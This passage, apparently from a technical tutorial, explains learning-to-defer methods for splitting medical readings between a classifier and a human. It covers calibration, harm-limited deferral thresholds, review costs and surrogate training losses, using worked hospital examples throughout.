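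Deferring based only on the first model's confidence fails when the second decider is a specialist. In one experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger model trained on every dog image in ImageNet and a varying share of the other images. Taking the larger model's confidence into account as well added little when that model had seen all the other images, but clearly helped when it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, because the simpler rule kept sending it non-dog images.

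Because of noisy labels, both models were close to guessing on some classes, so the small model's low confidence triggered deferrals that could not help. Similarly, a model unsure about a scan too blurred for anyone to read would defer to a radiologist who could not help.

Rules trained on both models' past answers avoided much of this waste, and they needed only the small model's output to decide whether to defer. But when the larger model had seen 8% of the other images, the gap between the two models was harder to predict, and one trained rule fitted its training data but failed on new images. A complex rule can do worse than a threshold if it learns a spurious pattern in $h$.

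### Two calibrated deciders are not enough

Suppose the human also gives a probability with every reading, and the human's and the model's probabilities are both calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that following whichever of the two is more confident is still not a safe policy, and that no better formula exists.

A fixed formula for turning the deciders' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer might average them, take a vote or follow the more confident decider. Unless the formula essentially always follows the same decider, there is some situation in which it is less accurate than the worst decider, even though all of them are calibrated.

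The proof builds such a situation out of pieces, and a small version is easy to check. In these 32 cases, the policy is to follow whoever is more confident:

| Cases | Truth | Classifier's probability of "yes" | Human's probability of "yes" | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.80 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | 0.80 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 0.25 | 0.80 | Yes |
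| 12 | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |

Both deciders are calibrated. For example, when the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, the answer is "yes" in 12 cases out of 15, and when it gives 0.25, the answer is "yes" in one case out of four. Each decider alone makes 4 errors, but the policy makes 6. The policy follows the more confident decider, so it errs when one says "yes" at 0.80 and the other says "no" at 0.75, because the truth in those cases is always "no". Calibration describes how often the classifier is right over all the cases where it gives 0.80, so a calibrated classifier can still be wrong in every one of those cases where the human disagrees.

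The theorem allows one exception, in which one party decides every case unless the other is certain. This works because a calibrated decider who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, whereas one who gives 0.95 is sometimes wrong. Peng and colleagues mention automated line calls in tennis as an example. The theorem also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the loss is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the deciders' probabilities is never worse than relying on the worst decider.

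A learned deferral rule avoids this problem because it uses past cases that record the classifier's answer, the human's answer and the truth together. For the table, such records would show that the human is right in all 15 cases where the classifier gives 0.80, but in only one of the four where it gives 0.25. The rule would defer the 15 and automate the rest, making one error in 32. No confidence threshold could do the same, because the rule defers cases on which the classifier is 80% confident and automates some on which it is 75% confident.

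In general, if the rule knows $m$ and $h$ for each kind of case and chooses the larger, its accuracy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{m,h\}\big]\;\ge\;\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[m],\,\mathbb{E}[h]\big\},$$

so it can't do worse than the better decider. The identity at the start of this section also shows which records are needed. Score a past case +1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score for a kind of case is $h-m$. One of the trained rules of Jitkrittum and colleagues learns to predict this score.

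### How finely the rule must sort cases

So far, "kind of case" has meant one of three groups, which the hospital took from the classifier's confidence levels. Sorting the cases differently might give a different answer. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out how finely cases have to be sorted.

In this model, the deferral rule estimates the human's chance of being right on a case and defers if the estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence. The estimate is calibrated for some way of grouping cases, meaning that it equals the human's actual accuracy within each group. By Theorem 4.1, if ties are negligible, the rule is the best possible exactly when no group mixes cases that the human should decide with cases that the classifier should decide.

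Group B could easily break this condition. Suppose that 100 of its 300 patients have detailed notes from an earlier examination, which the human reads before looking at the scan. The human is right on 97 of these patients and on 143 of the other 200, which keeps the total at 240. The classifier is right on 85% of each subgroup. An estimate of 0.80 for the human's accuracy across group B is calibrated, but it leads the hospital to automate all 300 scans, for 255 correct readings. If the rule instead estimated 0.97 for patients with notes and 0.715 for those without, it would defer the 100 and automate the 200, for 97 + 170 = 267 correct readings.

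Under the theorem, the more finely a person's accuracy varies from case to case, the more finely the rule must sort cases. This is awkward for highly skilled humans because, as Nalisnick and colleagues note, in the extreme the rule has to capture so much of what the human knows that it may make the human unnecessary. In practice, the rule should receive the classifier's output as well as the data on the case. Otherwise its groups must also reproduce the distinctions that the classifier makes, and few implementations check whether they do.

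All this assumes that the hospital's system records which patients have notes. If only the human can see them, this is hidden information, and Corollary 4.2 applies. The best the rule can do is average the human's accuracy over everything it can't see. In group B that average is 0.80, so it automates all 300 scans and gets 12 fewer right than a rule that knew about the notes. More training data wouldn't recover those 12, and neither would a better algorithm, because patients with and without notes look the same to the rule. If $z$ stands for the hidden information, the loss on cases of kind $x$ is

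$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\max\{m,\,h(z)\}\big]-\max\big\{m,\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[h(z)]\big\}.$$

It is zero only when the hidden information never changes which decider is better. But hidden information is one of the main reasons to involve a human, because a human who sees only the recorded data cannot outperform a classifier that already makes the best possible use of it.

The hospital could record whether notes exist, without recording what they contain, and recover all 12 readings. It could also have the human read every scan and combine the human's answer with the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues find that hidden information poses no special difficulty for that method, but the hospital would lose the human time that deferral saves.

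Combining also has an advantage when the classifier and the human each have information the other lacks. In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the classifier sees one two-valued feature, the human sees another, and there are four possible labels. If the features are independent coin flips and the label records both, each decider knows half the label and must guess the rest, so each is right half the time. At least one of them is right in three quarters of cases, so even a deferral rule that always picks the right decider can't exceed that accuracy. Combining the two features would give the right label every time.

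The theorem's simplifications mostly make its result optimistic. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the classifier and the human are both calibrated, which is difficult to verify in practice. They also leave out the problems that a real rule would have because it is learned from data.

### Testing whether the human adds anything

Before building a deferral system, a hospital might want evidence that its readers use information the classifier doesn't. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) provides a test. It starts with a set of cases that are nearly indistinguishable to a chosen class of models, meaning that no model's predictions within the set have more than a small covariance, $\alpha$, with the true outcome. The test then checks whether the human's predictions have a covariance above $\alpha$ with the outcome in the same set.

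Suppose the classifier reads all 200 scans in group C as positive. It is right on 120, so 80 are actually negative. According to the four joint outcomes, the human says "positive" for 100 of the 120 and for 30 of the 80. The covariance between the human's answers and the truth is

$$\frac{100}{200}-\frac{120}{200}\times\frac{130}{200}=0.11.$$

Alur and colleagues prove that a linear prediction from the human's answers has a squared error at least $4\,\text{Cov}^2-2\alpha$ below that of any model in the class. For models that can't tell these 200 scans apart at all, $\alpha$ is zero, so the squared error falls from 0.24 by at least 0.048. They also prove a converse for models that give yes-or-no answers. If some model in the class fully accounted for the link between the human's answers and the truth, the covariance could not exceed $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. A larger covariance is evidence that the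 human contributes something no model in the class captures.

The test was applied to eight leading algorithms and three radiologists detecting partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the algorithms'. But in a subset of 148 images (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified every image as positive, while each radiologist's readings correlated more strongly with the truth than any algorithm's. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information the algorithms lacked and must have read the images differently.

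It would be natural to conclude that the hospital should defer those 148 images. The published rates imply that 106 were truly positive and 42 negative, which is enough to check. Because the algorithms always say "positive", the human-only-right cases are the negatives that a radiologist recognised, and the classifier-only-right cases are the positives that a radiologist missed:

| Decider | Only the radiologist right | Only the algorithms right | Total right of 148 |
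|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm | – | – | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Deferring to radiologist 1 would fix 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs, a net gain of one correct reading. Deferring to radiologist 2 would be a net loss of nine. If a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm, deferring to any of the three radiologists would do more harm than using the algorithms. Deferral replaces the classifier's judgment with the human's, which can be informative without being accurate enough to justify the replacement. The method of Alur and colleagues feeds the human's answer into a new prediction, so it can use information that deferral would waste.

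In their other experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to get out of an escape room and guessed which had succeeded. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time, and a model using 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time. Yet among photographs to which the model gave similar scores, people's guesses correlated with the truth, so here too they contained information that this class of models, shallow decision trees, did not capture. A richer class might have captured it.

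### When the classifier is better almost everywhere

All of this assumes that $h$ exceeds $m$ in some cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system for which such cases may be rare. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Park (2026) reports the results in the Korean outlet iNews24. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

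If these averages applied to every kind of case, the accuracy-optimal rule would defer nothing, but the averages can't establish that they do. The physicians with references could have been right where the system was wrong on 0% to 17% of the hard cases, or up to about 52 of the 304, and on 0% to 20% of the emergency cases. If the system's failures were concentrated in a recognisable kind of illness that physicians handle better, the result of Okati and colleagues would still apply and deferring that kind would help, but deferral would not help if the failures were scattered unpredictably. To find out which is true, someone would have to publish both sets of answers case by case.

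The comparison also depends on who the human is. Park relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists and internists, whereas a real hospital would send cases this hard to specialists or a team. The relevant $h$ is the accuracy of whoever would receive the deferred case, and a specialist's might be much higher than 36%. A simulation also removes much of the hidden information a doctor gets from being in the room with a patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

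Even if the system proved more accurate than physicians on every recognisable kind of case, full automation could still harm patients whom a physician would have diagnosed correctly. By the identity, deferring any kind of case to spare some of these patients would lose more correct diagnoses than it gained. Deferral could then be justified only by a limit on harm or by giving extra weight to the patients harmed.

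## Deriving the deferral threshold from a limit on harm

To enforce a limit on harm, a hospital has to turn it into a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and the right threshold depends on what the hospital knows about its human readers. Suppose for now that it knows $m$ and $h$ exactly for every kind of case and measures harm against the human reading every scan alone.

### A bound that needs no data on the human

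Automating a scan can cause harm only if the classifier misreads it, so the human-only-right rate is at most $1-m$, regardless of who the human is. If the classifier is calibrated and the hospital automates only scans with confidence of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the expected harm among automated scans is at most $\varepsilon$. This is Chow's ceiling on the error rate, applied to harm.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the threshold is 0.95, so the hospital automates only group A. The bound on harm is 4% of those patients, or 20 people, and the true number is 15. If the human reader never made a mistake, the bound would be exact, because every misreading by the classifier would then count as harm.

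Like Chow's rule, this one ignores whether the human would do any better. It defers group B and so gives up 15 correct readings.

The hospital also has to decide whether the limit applies at every confidence level or only on average. If it applies at every level, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ gives a threshold of 0.90, which excludes group B from automation. If it applies only on average, the hospital could automate both groups A and B, because the classifier misreads 65 of their 800 scans, or 8.1%, which keeps average harm below 10%. Patients in group B would then be guaranteed only a 15% limit on harm.

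### What the human's accuracy adds

Knowing $h$ as well often doesn't tighten the bound. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies the equivalent quantity in medicine, the share of patients who would do well untreated and badly if treated. The two accuracies restrict the human-only-right rate to between $\max\{0,h-m\}$ and $\min\{h,1-m\}$, and this range can't be narrowed without further information. The upper limit is $1-m$ whenever $m+h\ge 1$, so the human's accuracy lowers it only if the human is right less often than the classifier is wrong. This is not true of any group in the hospital.

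Using $h$ can raise the lower limit. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that the tightest bounds for a whole change of policy come from applying these limits to each kind of case and averaging. Suppose replacing the human with the classifier on all 1,000 scans would harm 95 patients. From the overall accuracies of 0.855 and 0.84, we can conclude only that the number is between 0 and 145. Applying the limits to each group raises the minimum to 30, all in group C, and leaves the maximum at 145.

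Both ends of the range require extreme patterns. As Wu and colleagues point out, harm reaches the upper limit only if there are no cases that both deciders get right, or none that both get wrong. It reaches the lower limit only if one of the two is never the only one right. Between these extremes, everything depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human being right and the classifier being right on the same kind of case:

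$$q_{\text{human}}=h(1-m)-\rho\sqrt{h(1-h)\,m(1-m)}.$$

If the hospital can argue that the correlation isn't negative, the maximum drops from $1-m$ to $h(1-m)$. For groups A and B together, that lowers it from 65 harmed patients to 54. The true number is 45, because the correlation is mildly positive in both groups (0.10 in A and 0.14 in B).

For yes-or-no questions the hospital can often skip the bounds and calculate the rate. When there are only two answers, the human and the classifier disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The disagreement rate $d$ is therefore $q_{\text{human}}+q_{\text{classifier}}$, and $h-m$ is $q_{\text{human}}-q_{\text{classifier}}$. Adding the two and halving gives

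$$q_{\text{human}}=\tfrac12\,(d+h-m).$$

In group A the two disagree on 60 of 500 scans, so $d=0.12$. The formula gives $(0.12-0.06)/2=0.03$, which matches the 15 patients in the records.

This is useful because a hospital can measure disagreement without knowing the correct diagnosis. If it has reliable figures for $m$ and $h$, it could have a radiologist read a sample of this week's scans and get $d$ immediately, while verified diagnoses might take months. Even without $m$ and $h$, the harm rate can't exceed $d$. With three or more possible labels, the human and the classifier can disagree and both be wrong, so the formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate.

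### Thresholds for a given harm aversion

The objective of Richens and colleagues amounts to benefit minus $1+\lambda$ times harm. Automating a kind of case is worthwhile under this objective when

$$q_{\text{classifier}}>(1+\lambda)\,q_{\text{human}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m-h>\lambda\,q_{\text{human}}.$$

In the second form, automation is worthwhile when the classifier's lead in accuracy exceeds its harm rate multiplied by the harm aversion $\lambda$. In group A the lead is 0.06 and the harm rate is 0.03, so automation is worthwhile for any $\lambda$ below 2. In group B the lead is 0.05 and the harm rate is 0.10, so $\lambda$ has to be below 0.5. In group C the classifier has no lead, so no positive $\lambda$ justifies automation.

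Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, derive a more general rule for medical treatments. They assign one value to helping a patient, another to harming one, and a penalty to treating at all. Their rule reduces to the one above when harming counts $1+\lambda$ times as much as helping and treating carries no penalty. They can't evaluate it exactly because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, so they look for rules that limit the worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy. When they applied this method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the resulting rules varied substantially with the weight on harm and the comparison policy.

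To express the harm-averse rule as a threshold on confidence, the hospital needs $q_{\text{human}}$ in terms of $m$ and $h$. There are three natural assumptions:

- If the two deciders' errors are independent given the case, $q_{\text{human}}=h(1-m)$. The hospital should automate when the classifier's odds of being right, $m/(1-m)$, are more than $1+\lambda$ times the human's odds, $h/(1-h)$.
- In the worst case, with $m+h\ge1$, the human would have been right every time the classifier is wrong. The rule is then to automate when $m>(h+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which means that the classifier's error rate must be below the human's divided by $1+\lambda$.
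- In the best case, a classifier that is more accurate than the human does no harm at all, so the threshold is just $h$.

For a human who is right 80% of the time, these give:

| Harm aversion $\lambda$ | Best case | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.950 |

At $\lambda=1$, for example, the human's odds of being correct are 4 to 1, so under independence the classifier needs odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. In the worst case, the classifier can make at most half as many errors as the human, so the threshold is 0.90.

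The last two columns are close because, when the human is right on 80% of scans, most of the classifier's errors fall on scans the human would have read correctly, even if the two sets of errors are unrelated. For a hospital without joint records, it therefore makes little difference whether it assumes the worst case or independence. Joint records are useful when the errors overlap heavily. Automating group B at $\lambda=1$ would require a correlation above 0.49.

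Independence is implausible when something the hospital doesn't record makes a case hard for both deciders. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) treats it as reasonable to assume that two outcomes rise and fall together when both depend on a shared trait, such as a patient's baseline severity. Here the shared trait could be image quality. Suppose half the scans in some group are clear and half are blurred, and that each decider is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurred ones, independently within each half. Each is then right on 80% of scans overall, and independence across the whole group would imply that only the human is right on 16% of them. The actual rate is 13.75%, because both deciders make most of their errors on the blurred scans and so are wrong together more often.

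Assuming independence can also understate the harm. If the classifier did badly on images from an old machine and the human did badly on images from a new one, with the same percentages, the actual rate would be 18.25%, and only the worst-case threshold would be safe. Recording the trait fixes the problem in either case, because the errors need to be independent only given the recorded data.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026) use the same kind of penalty in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* for treatments that unfold over several steps. They also have to assume a correlation, and they recommend varying it over a plausible range. For group B, the share of patients for whom only the human is right falls from 12% at a correlation of 0 to 7.7% at 0.3. At $\lambda=1$, automation is justified only if this share is below 5%, so the hospital should defer group B at any correlation in this range.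 Within the range, automating group B would harm at least 7.7% of its patients even though the classifier is more accurate than the human, an example of a result that Wu and colleagues call paradoxical.

### The most accurate rule under a limit on harm

A hospital board may find it easier to agree that at most 2% of patients should be worse off than to agree on a value of $\lambda$. The problem is then to find the most accurate rule whose harm rate is at most $\alpha$. Let $a(x)$ be the probability of automating a case of kind $x$:

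$$\text{maximise }\;\mathbb{E}\big[h+a\,(m-h)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[a\,q_{\text{human}}\big]\le\alpha.$$

The standard method is to subtract a penalty $k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of harm. The hospital then maximises $\mathbb{E}[a\,(m-h-k\,q_{\text{human}})]$ by automating whenever $m-h>k\,q_{\text{human}}$. This is the harm-averse rule with $k$ in place of $\lambda$, except that the hospital chooses $\alpha$, which determines $k$.

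In practice, the hospital ranks the groups by accuracy gained per unit of harm, $(m-h)/q_{\text{human}}$, and automates from the top until it has used up its allowance. The ratio is 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and negative for C. A limit of 2% allows 20 harmed patients among the 1,000. Automating all of A uses 15. Automating all of B would add 30, so the remaining 5 pay for a sixth of it, or 50 scans chosen at random. The expected number of correct readings is

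$$480+(42.5+200)+150=872.5,$$

where the bracket adds the 50 automated and 250 deferred scans in group B. Without the limit it would be 885.

| Limit $\alpha$ | Automated | Expected correct readings | Price of harm $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 840 | – |
| 1% | Two thirds of A | 860 | 2 |
| 2% | A and a sixth of B | 872.5 | 0.5 |
| 3% | A and half of B | 877.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 4.5% | A and B | 885 | 0 |

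The board can use the last column to check its judgment. With a 2% limit, it gives up half a correct reading for each patient it spares from harm, which rises to two correct readings with a 1% limit. If the board thinks two is too many, the 1% limit is too strict.

The random choice within group B is awkward, since two patients with indistinguishable scans may get different readers, but no value of $\lambda$ gives a harm rate of 2% without it. Below 0.5 the harm-averse rule automates all of B, for a rate of 4.5%, and above 0.5 it automates none, for a rate of 1.5%. At exactly 0.5, either choice is optimal for each patient in B. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) shows, for deferral between language models, that every best trade-off between error and cost corresponds to some multiplier. As the hospital's case shows, the multiplier may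 not be enough to identify the rule. A hospital unwilling to choose at random could automate group A alone and get 870 correct readings.

All of this uses the true human-only-right rates. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, solve the version in which only the two accuracies are available and the limit has to hold for every joint pattern consistent with them. The best rule then automates where

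$$\frac{m-h}{\min\{h,\,1-m\}}$$

exceeds a cutoff and the classifier is more accurate than the human. For the hospital, group A alone now uses the full allowance of 20, because all of the classifier's 20 errors there could be harm. The result is 870 correct readings, so at this limit the joint records are worth only 2.5 readings. At a limit of 4.5% they would be worth more. The worst-case rule would automate five ninths of group B, for about 878 correct readings instead of 885.

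### The general theorem

These calculations are a special case of a result in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024). The paper starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which gives the best test for choosing between two hypotheses when the rate of wrongly rejecting the first is fixed. The best test is the one that most often rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. It rejects the first when the data are more than $k$ times as probable under the second as under the first, with $k$ set by the permitted error rate. Ranking groups by accuracy gained per unit of harm follows the same logic.

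Their generalisation allows any number of options and constraints. For a deferral system the options are the possible labels plus "defer". Each option $j$ has an expected accuracy $\psi_0^j(x)$ on a case and uses up an amount $\psi_i^j(x)$ of each limited quantity $i$. If the limits lie strictly inside the range that some rule can achieve, there are constants $k_i$ such that the most accurate rule meeting them exactly picks the option with the largest

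$$\psi_0^j(x)-\sum_i k_i\,\psi_i^j(x)$$

and settles ties with suitable probabilities. If the constants are also non-negative, no rule that stays under the limits does better. Any equally good rule that meets the limits exactly has the same form, except on cases with probability zero.

With one constraint, a simple search finds $k$, because the constrained quantity moves in one direction as $k$ increases. In the hospital, harm drops from 4.5% to 1.5% as $k$ passes 0.5, and a tie-breaking probability of one sixth brings it to 2%.

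Charusaie and Samadi give an example in which ignoring ties raises the error rate. The human is always right, the data are useless, the classifier is right half the time, and the human can take at most a share $b$ of the cases. At the correct multiplier, deferring and automating score equally on every case. Resolving every tie by automating gives an error rate of 50%. Deferring a random share $b$ lowers it to $(1-b)/2$, which is 40% if the human can take a fifth of the cases.

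They also prove that allowing randomness makes the problem tractable. With finitely many kinds of case and a cap on deferrals, finding the best rule without randomness is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. The difficulty is the same as in packing a knapsack with items that can't be split. A harm limit also creates this difficulty, since each group of cases is an item that adds both accuracy and harm. A randomized rule avoids the difficulty because it can split a group, deferring some of its cases at random.

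Harm meets the formal condition in their appendix, which requires only that a constraint, averaged over the truth and the human's answers, depend on nothing but the case and the option chosen. Their informal description is stricter and seems to exclude harm, because they say that a constraint can't depend on the human's decision when the classifier decides the case. Harm also isn't among the constraints they list, which include caps on deferral and several definitions of fairness.

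With harm as the constraint, the theorem has an odd consequence, because it chooses the automated answer as well as the decider. Suppose the truth and the human's answer have these joint probabilities for some kind of case:

| Truth | Human answers "yes" | Human answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 50% |
| No | 18% | 30% |

An automated "yes" would be right 52% of the time and cause harm 30% of the time. An automated "no" would be right 48% of the time and cause harm only 2% of the time, because the human hardly ever recognises a true "yes". Deferring would be right 32% of the time. At $k=1$ the three options score 0.22, 0.46 and 0.32, so the best rule answers "no" even though "yes" is more likely to be true. A doctor would find that hard to defend to a patient, but the hospital can avoid it by fixing the classifier's answers in advance and applying the theorem only to the choice between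 the classifier and the human.

A second constraint adds a second multiplier, but the two constraints may be incompatible. Suppose the hospital wants at most 2% harm and its reader has limited time, as in the problem that Okati and colleagues studied. The least harmful way to automate 550 scans is to take all of group A and 50 from group B, which harms 20 patients in expectation. Automating more would exceed the harm limit, so no threshold can meet both constraints unless the reader has time for at least 450 scans.

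Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on fairness constraints. On census data, with a simulated human whose predictions were right for 85% of white people and 60% of others, the trained rules kept a measure of racial disparity within the chosen limits on new data. On 24,802 tweets, a tight limit on disparity in flagging offensive language produced a rule that performed much like the human alone. Neither experiment limited harm, so the results support the general method but don't show how well a harm limit holds in practice.

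### The price of a review and unequal errors

Human reviews also cost money. If a review costs $c$, measured as a fraction of the cost of a misreading, automation saves $c$ and the harm-averse rule becomes: automate when

$$q_{\text{classifier}}+c>(1+\lambda)\,q_{\text{human}}.$$

For group C with $\lambda=0$, the break-even price is $0.25-0.10=0.15$. Deferring the group's 200 scans gains 30 correct readings, so it is worthwhile if each review costs less than 15% of a misreading. At $\lambda=1$, harm aversion raises the break-even price to 0.40 for group C and 0.05 for group B, whose scans would not be worth deferring at any price if $\lambda$ were zero.

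*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates the break-even price for a whole system by dividing the fall in the cost of automated errors by the deferral rate. This formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Deferring group C removes 80 of the classifier's errors, so the formula gives $80/200=0.40$. The actual reader makes 50 errors on those scans, which brings the price back down to $(80-50)/200=0.15$.

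So far a missed disease and a false alarm have counted equally. Let their costs be $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{alarm}}$, and let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the answer is "yes". An automated "no" costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and an automated "yes" costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. Without a human, the system should answer "yes" when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{alarm}}}.$$

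If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, this cutoff is $1/11$, or about 0.09.

A human adds a third option. If the human errs at rate $e$ whatever the truth, and $c$ is now in the same units as the other costs, a review costs $c+e\,[p\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}]$. Comparing this with each automated answer gives two cutoffs:

$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{c+e\,C_{\text{alarm}}}{(1-e)\,C_{\text{miss}}+e\,C_{\text{alarm}}},\qquad p_{\text{high}}=1-\frac{c+e\,C_{\text{miss}}}{(1-e)\,C_{\text{alarm}}+e\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

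The system answers "no" below the lower cutoff and "yes" above the upper one, and defers in between. When both errors cost 1, this simplifies to deferring whenever confidence is below $1-e-c$, the human's accuracy minus the price of a review. With the costs at 10 and 1 and a review at 0.2, the deferred range is:

| Human's error rate | Deferred range of $p$, $\lambda=0$ | Deferred range of $p$, $\lambda=1$ |
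|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 0.01 to 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.03 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.03 to 0.37 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

The human's errors have little effect on the lower cutoff but a large effect on the upper one. If the disease is probably present, an automated "yes" risks only a false alarm, whereas deferring to a fallible human might replace a correct "yes" with a miss, which is a more serious error. Harm aversion widens the deferral range at both ends. If the human is perfect, every automated error is harm, so a harm aversion of $\lambda$ multiplies the loss from both kinds of automated error by $1+\lambda$.

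Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study the two-cutoff policy for a reviewer who is always right and has time for a fixed number of cases. When all errors count equally, a review prevents $\min\{p,1-p\}$ errors in expectation, so the reviewer should take the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5. They leave unequal costs to future work, but the extension is short. Each review then reduces expected cost by $\min\{p\,C_{\text{miss}},(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}\}$, which peaks at the cutoff between automated negative and positive answers. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the most valuable case to review is about 91% likely to be negative, and sending the reviewer the cases nearest 0.5 would waste much of their time.

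The peak value is also the most that any review can be worth:

$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{alarm}}}.$$

This ceiling on the break-even price is always less than the cost of a false alarm, because the system could answer "yes" to everything and incur no more than that cost per case. Singh and colleagues report that, with a false alarm costing 1, their break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. The first figure is just under its ceiling of 0.83, but the second is far above its ceiling of 0.98, which is impossible with calibrated probabilities. If the calculation is correct, most of the apparent value of human review in that case came from compensating for the classifier's miscalibrated probabilities, and recalibrating the classifier might have achieved much of that value at lower cost.

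## Training the rule that decides who decides

The thresholds so far require knowing $m$ and $h$ for every kind of case. A hospital instead has a file of past scans, each with its recorded data, the true diagnosis and the human's reading. It has to learn the deferral rule, and often the classifier as well, from that file.

The natural goal is the pair that makes the fewest errors on the file, but the error count is hard to minimise directly. A neural network learns by changing its parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Most small changes leave every scan with the same decider and the same answer, so the error count doesn't change and gives no direction for the next step. When it does change, it jumps by at least one error. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Much of the theory is about when minimising the surrogate also minimises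 the errors.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. For a yes-or-no question the network gives each scan three scores, $g_{\text{yes}}$, $g_{\text{no}}$ and $g_{\text{defer}}$, and turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The system takes the option with the largest share. If $y$ is the true label, the loss on a training case is

$$L=-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}\{\text{human right}\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}.$$

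Suppose the scores for a scan are 2, 0 and 1, and the truth is "yes". The shares are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the human misread this scan, the loss is $-\log 0.67=0.41$, and training pushes up only the share of "yes". If the human read it correctly, the loss is $0.41+1.41=1.82$, and training pushes up the shares of both "yes" and "defer".

Over many cases of one kind, the log share of each label is weighted by how often that label is true, and the log share of "defer" is weighted by $h$. A weighted sum of logs is highest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so the best share for each label is its probability divided by $1+h$, and the best share for "defer" is $h/(1+h)$. In group B, the shares are 0.47 for the classifier's answer and 0.44 for deferring, so the system automates. In group C, they are 0.34 and 0.43, so it defers.

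The core of the consistency theorem is that the function with the lowest average loss, out of all possible functions, is also the most accurate rule. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so it doesn't guarantee how well a rule trained on 2,000 scans will perform.

Their experiments are more informative about small samples. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a simulated human who identified five classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the system trained on this loss was right 70.1% of the time. A system that used one network to classify and another to predict the human's errors, then followed the more confident of the two, was right 62.3% of the time. A system trained on the older loss of Madras and colleagues, which is not consistent, learned never to defer. The classifier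 always looked like the better choice because its training loss fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant.

### Getting a usable estimate of the human's accuracy

A rule that only has to pick the larger share doesn't require the value of $h$, but a limit on harm does, because the thresholds derived from that limit depend on $h$. If the deferral share is $p=h/(1+h)$, the hospital can in principle recover $h$ as $p/(1-p)$.

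Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed why this goes wrong. The formula gives a valid probability only when the deferral share is at most one half, and nothing in the network enforces that limit. A share of 0.6, for example, implies that the human is right 150% of the time. In their CIFAR-10 simulation, the estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

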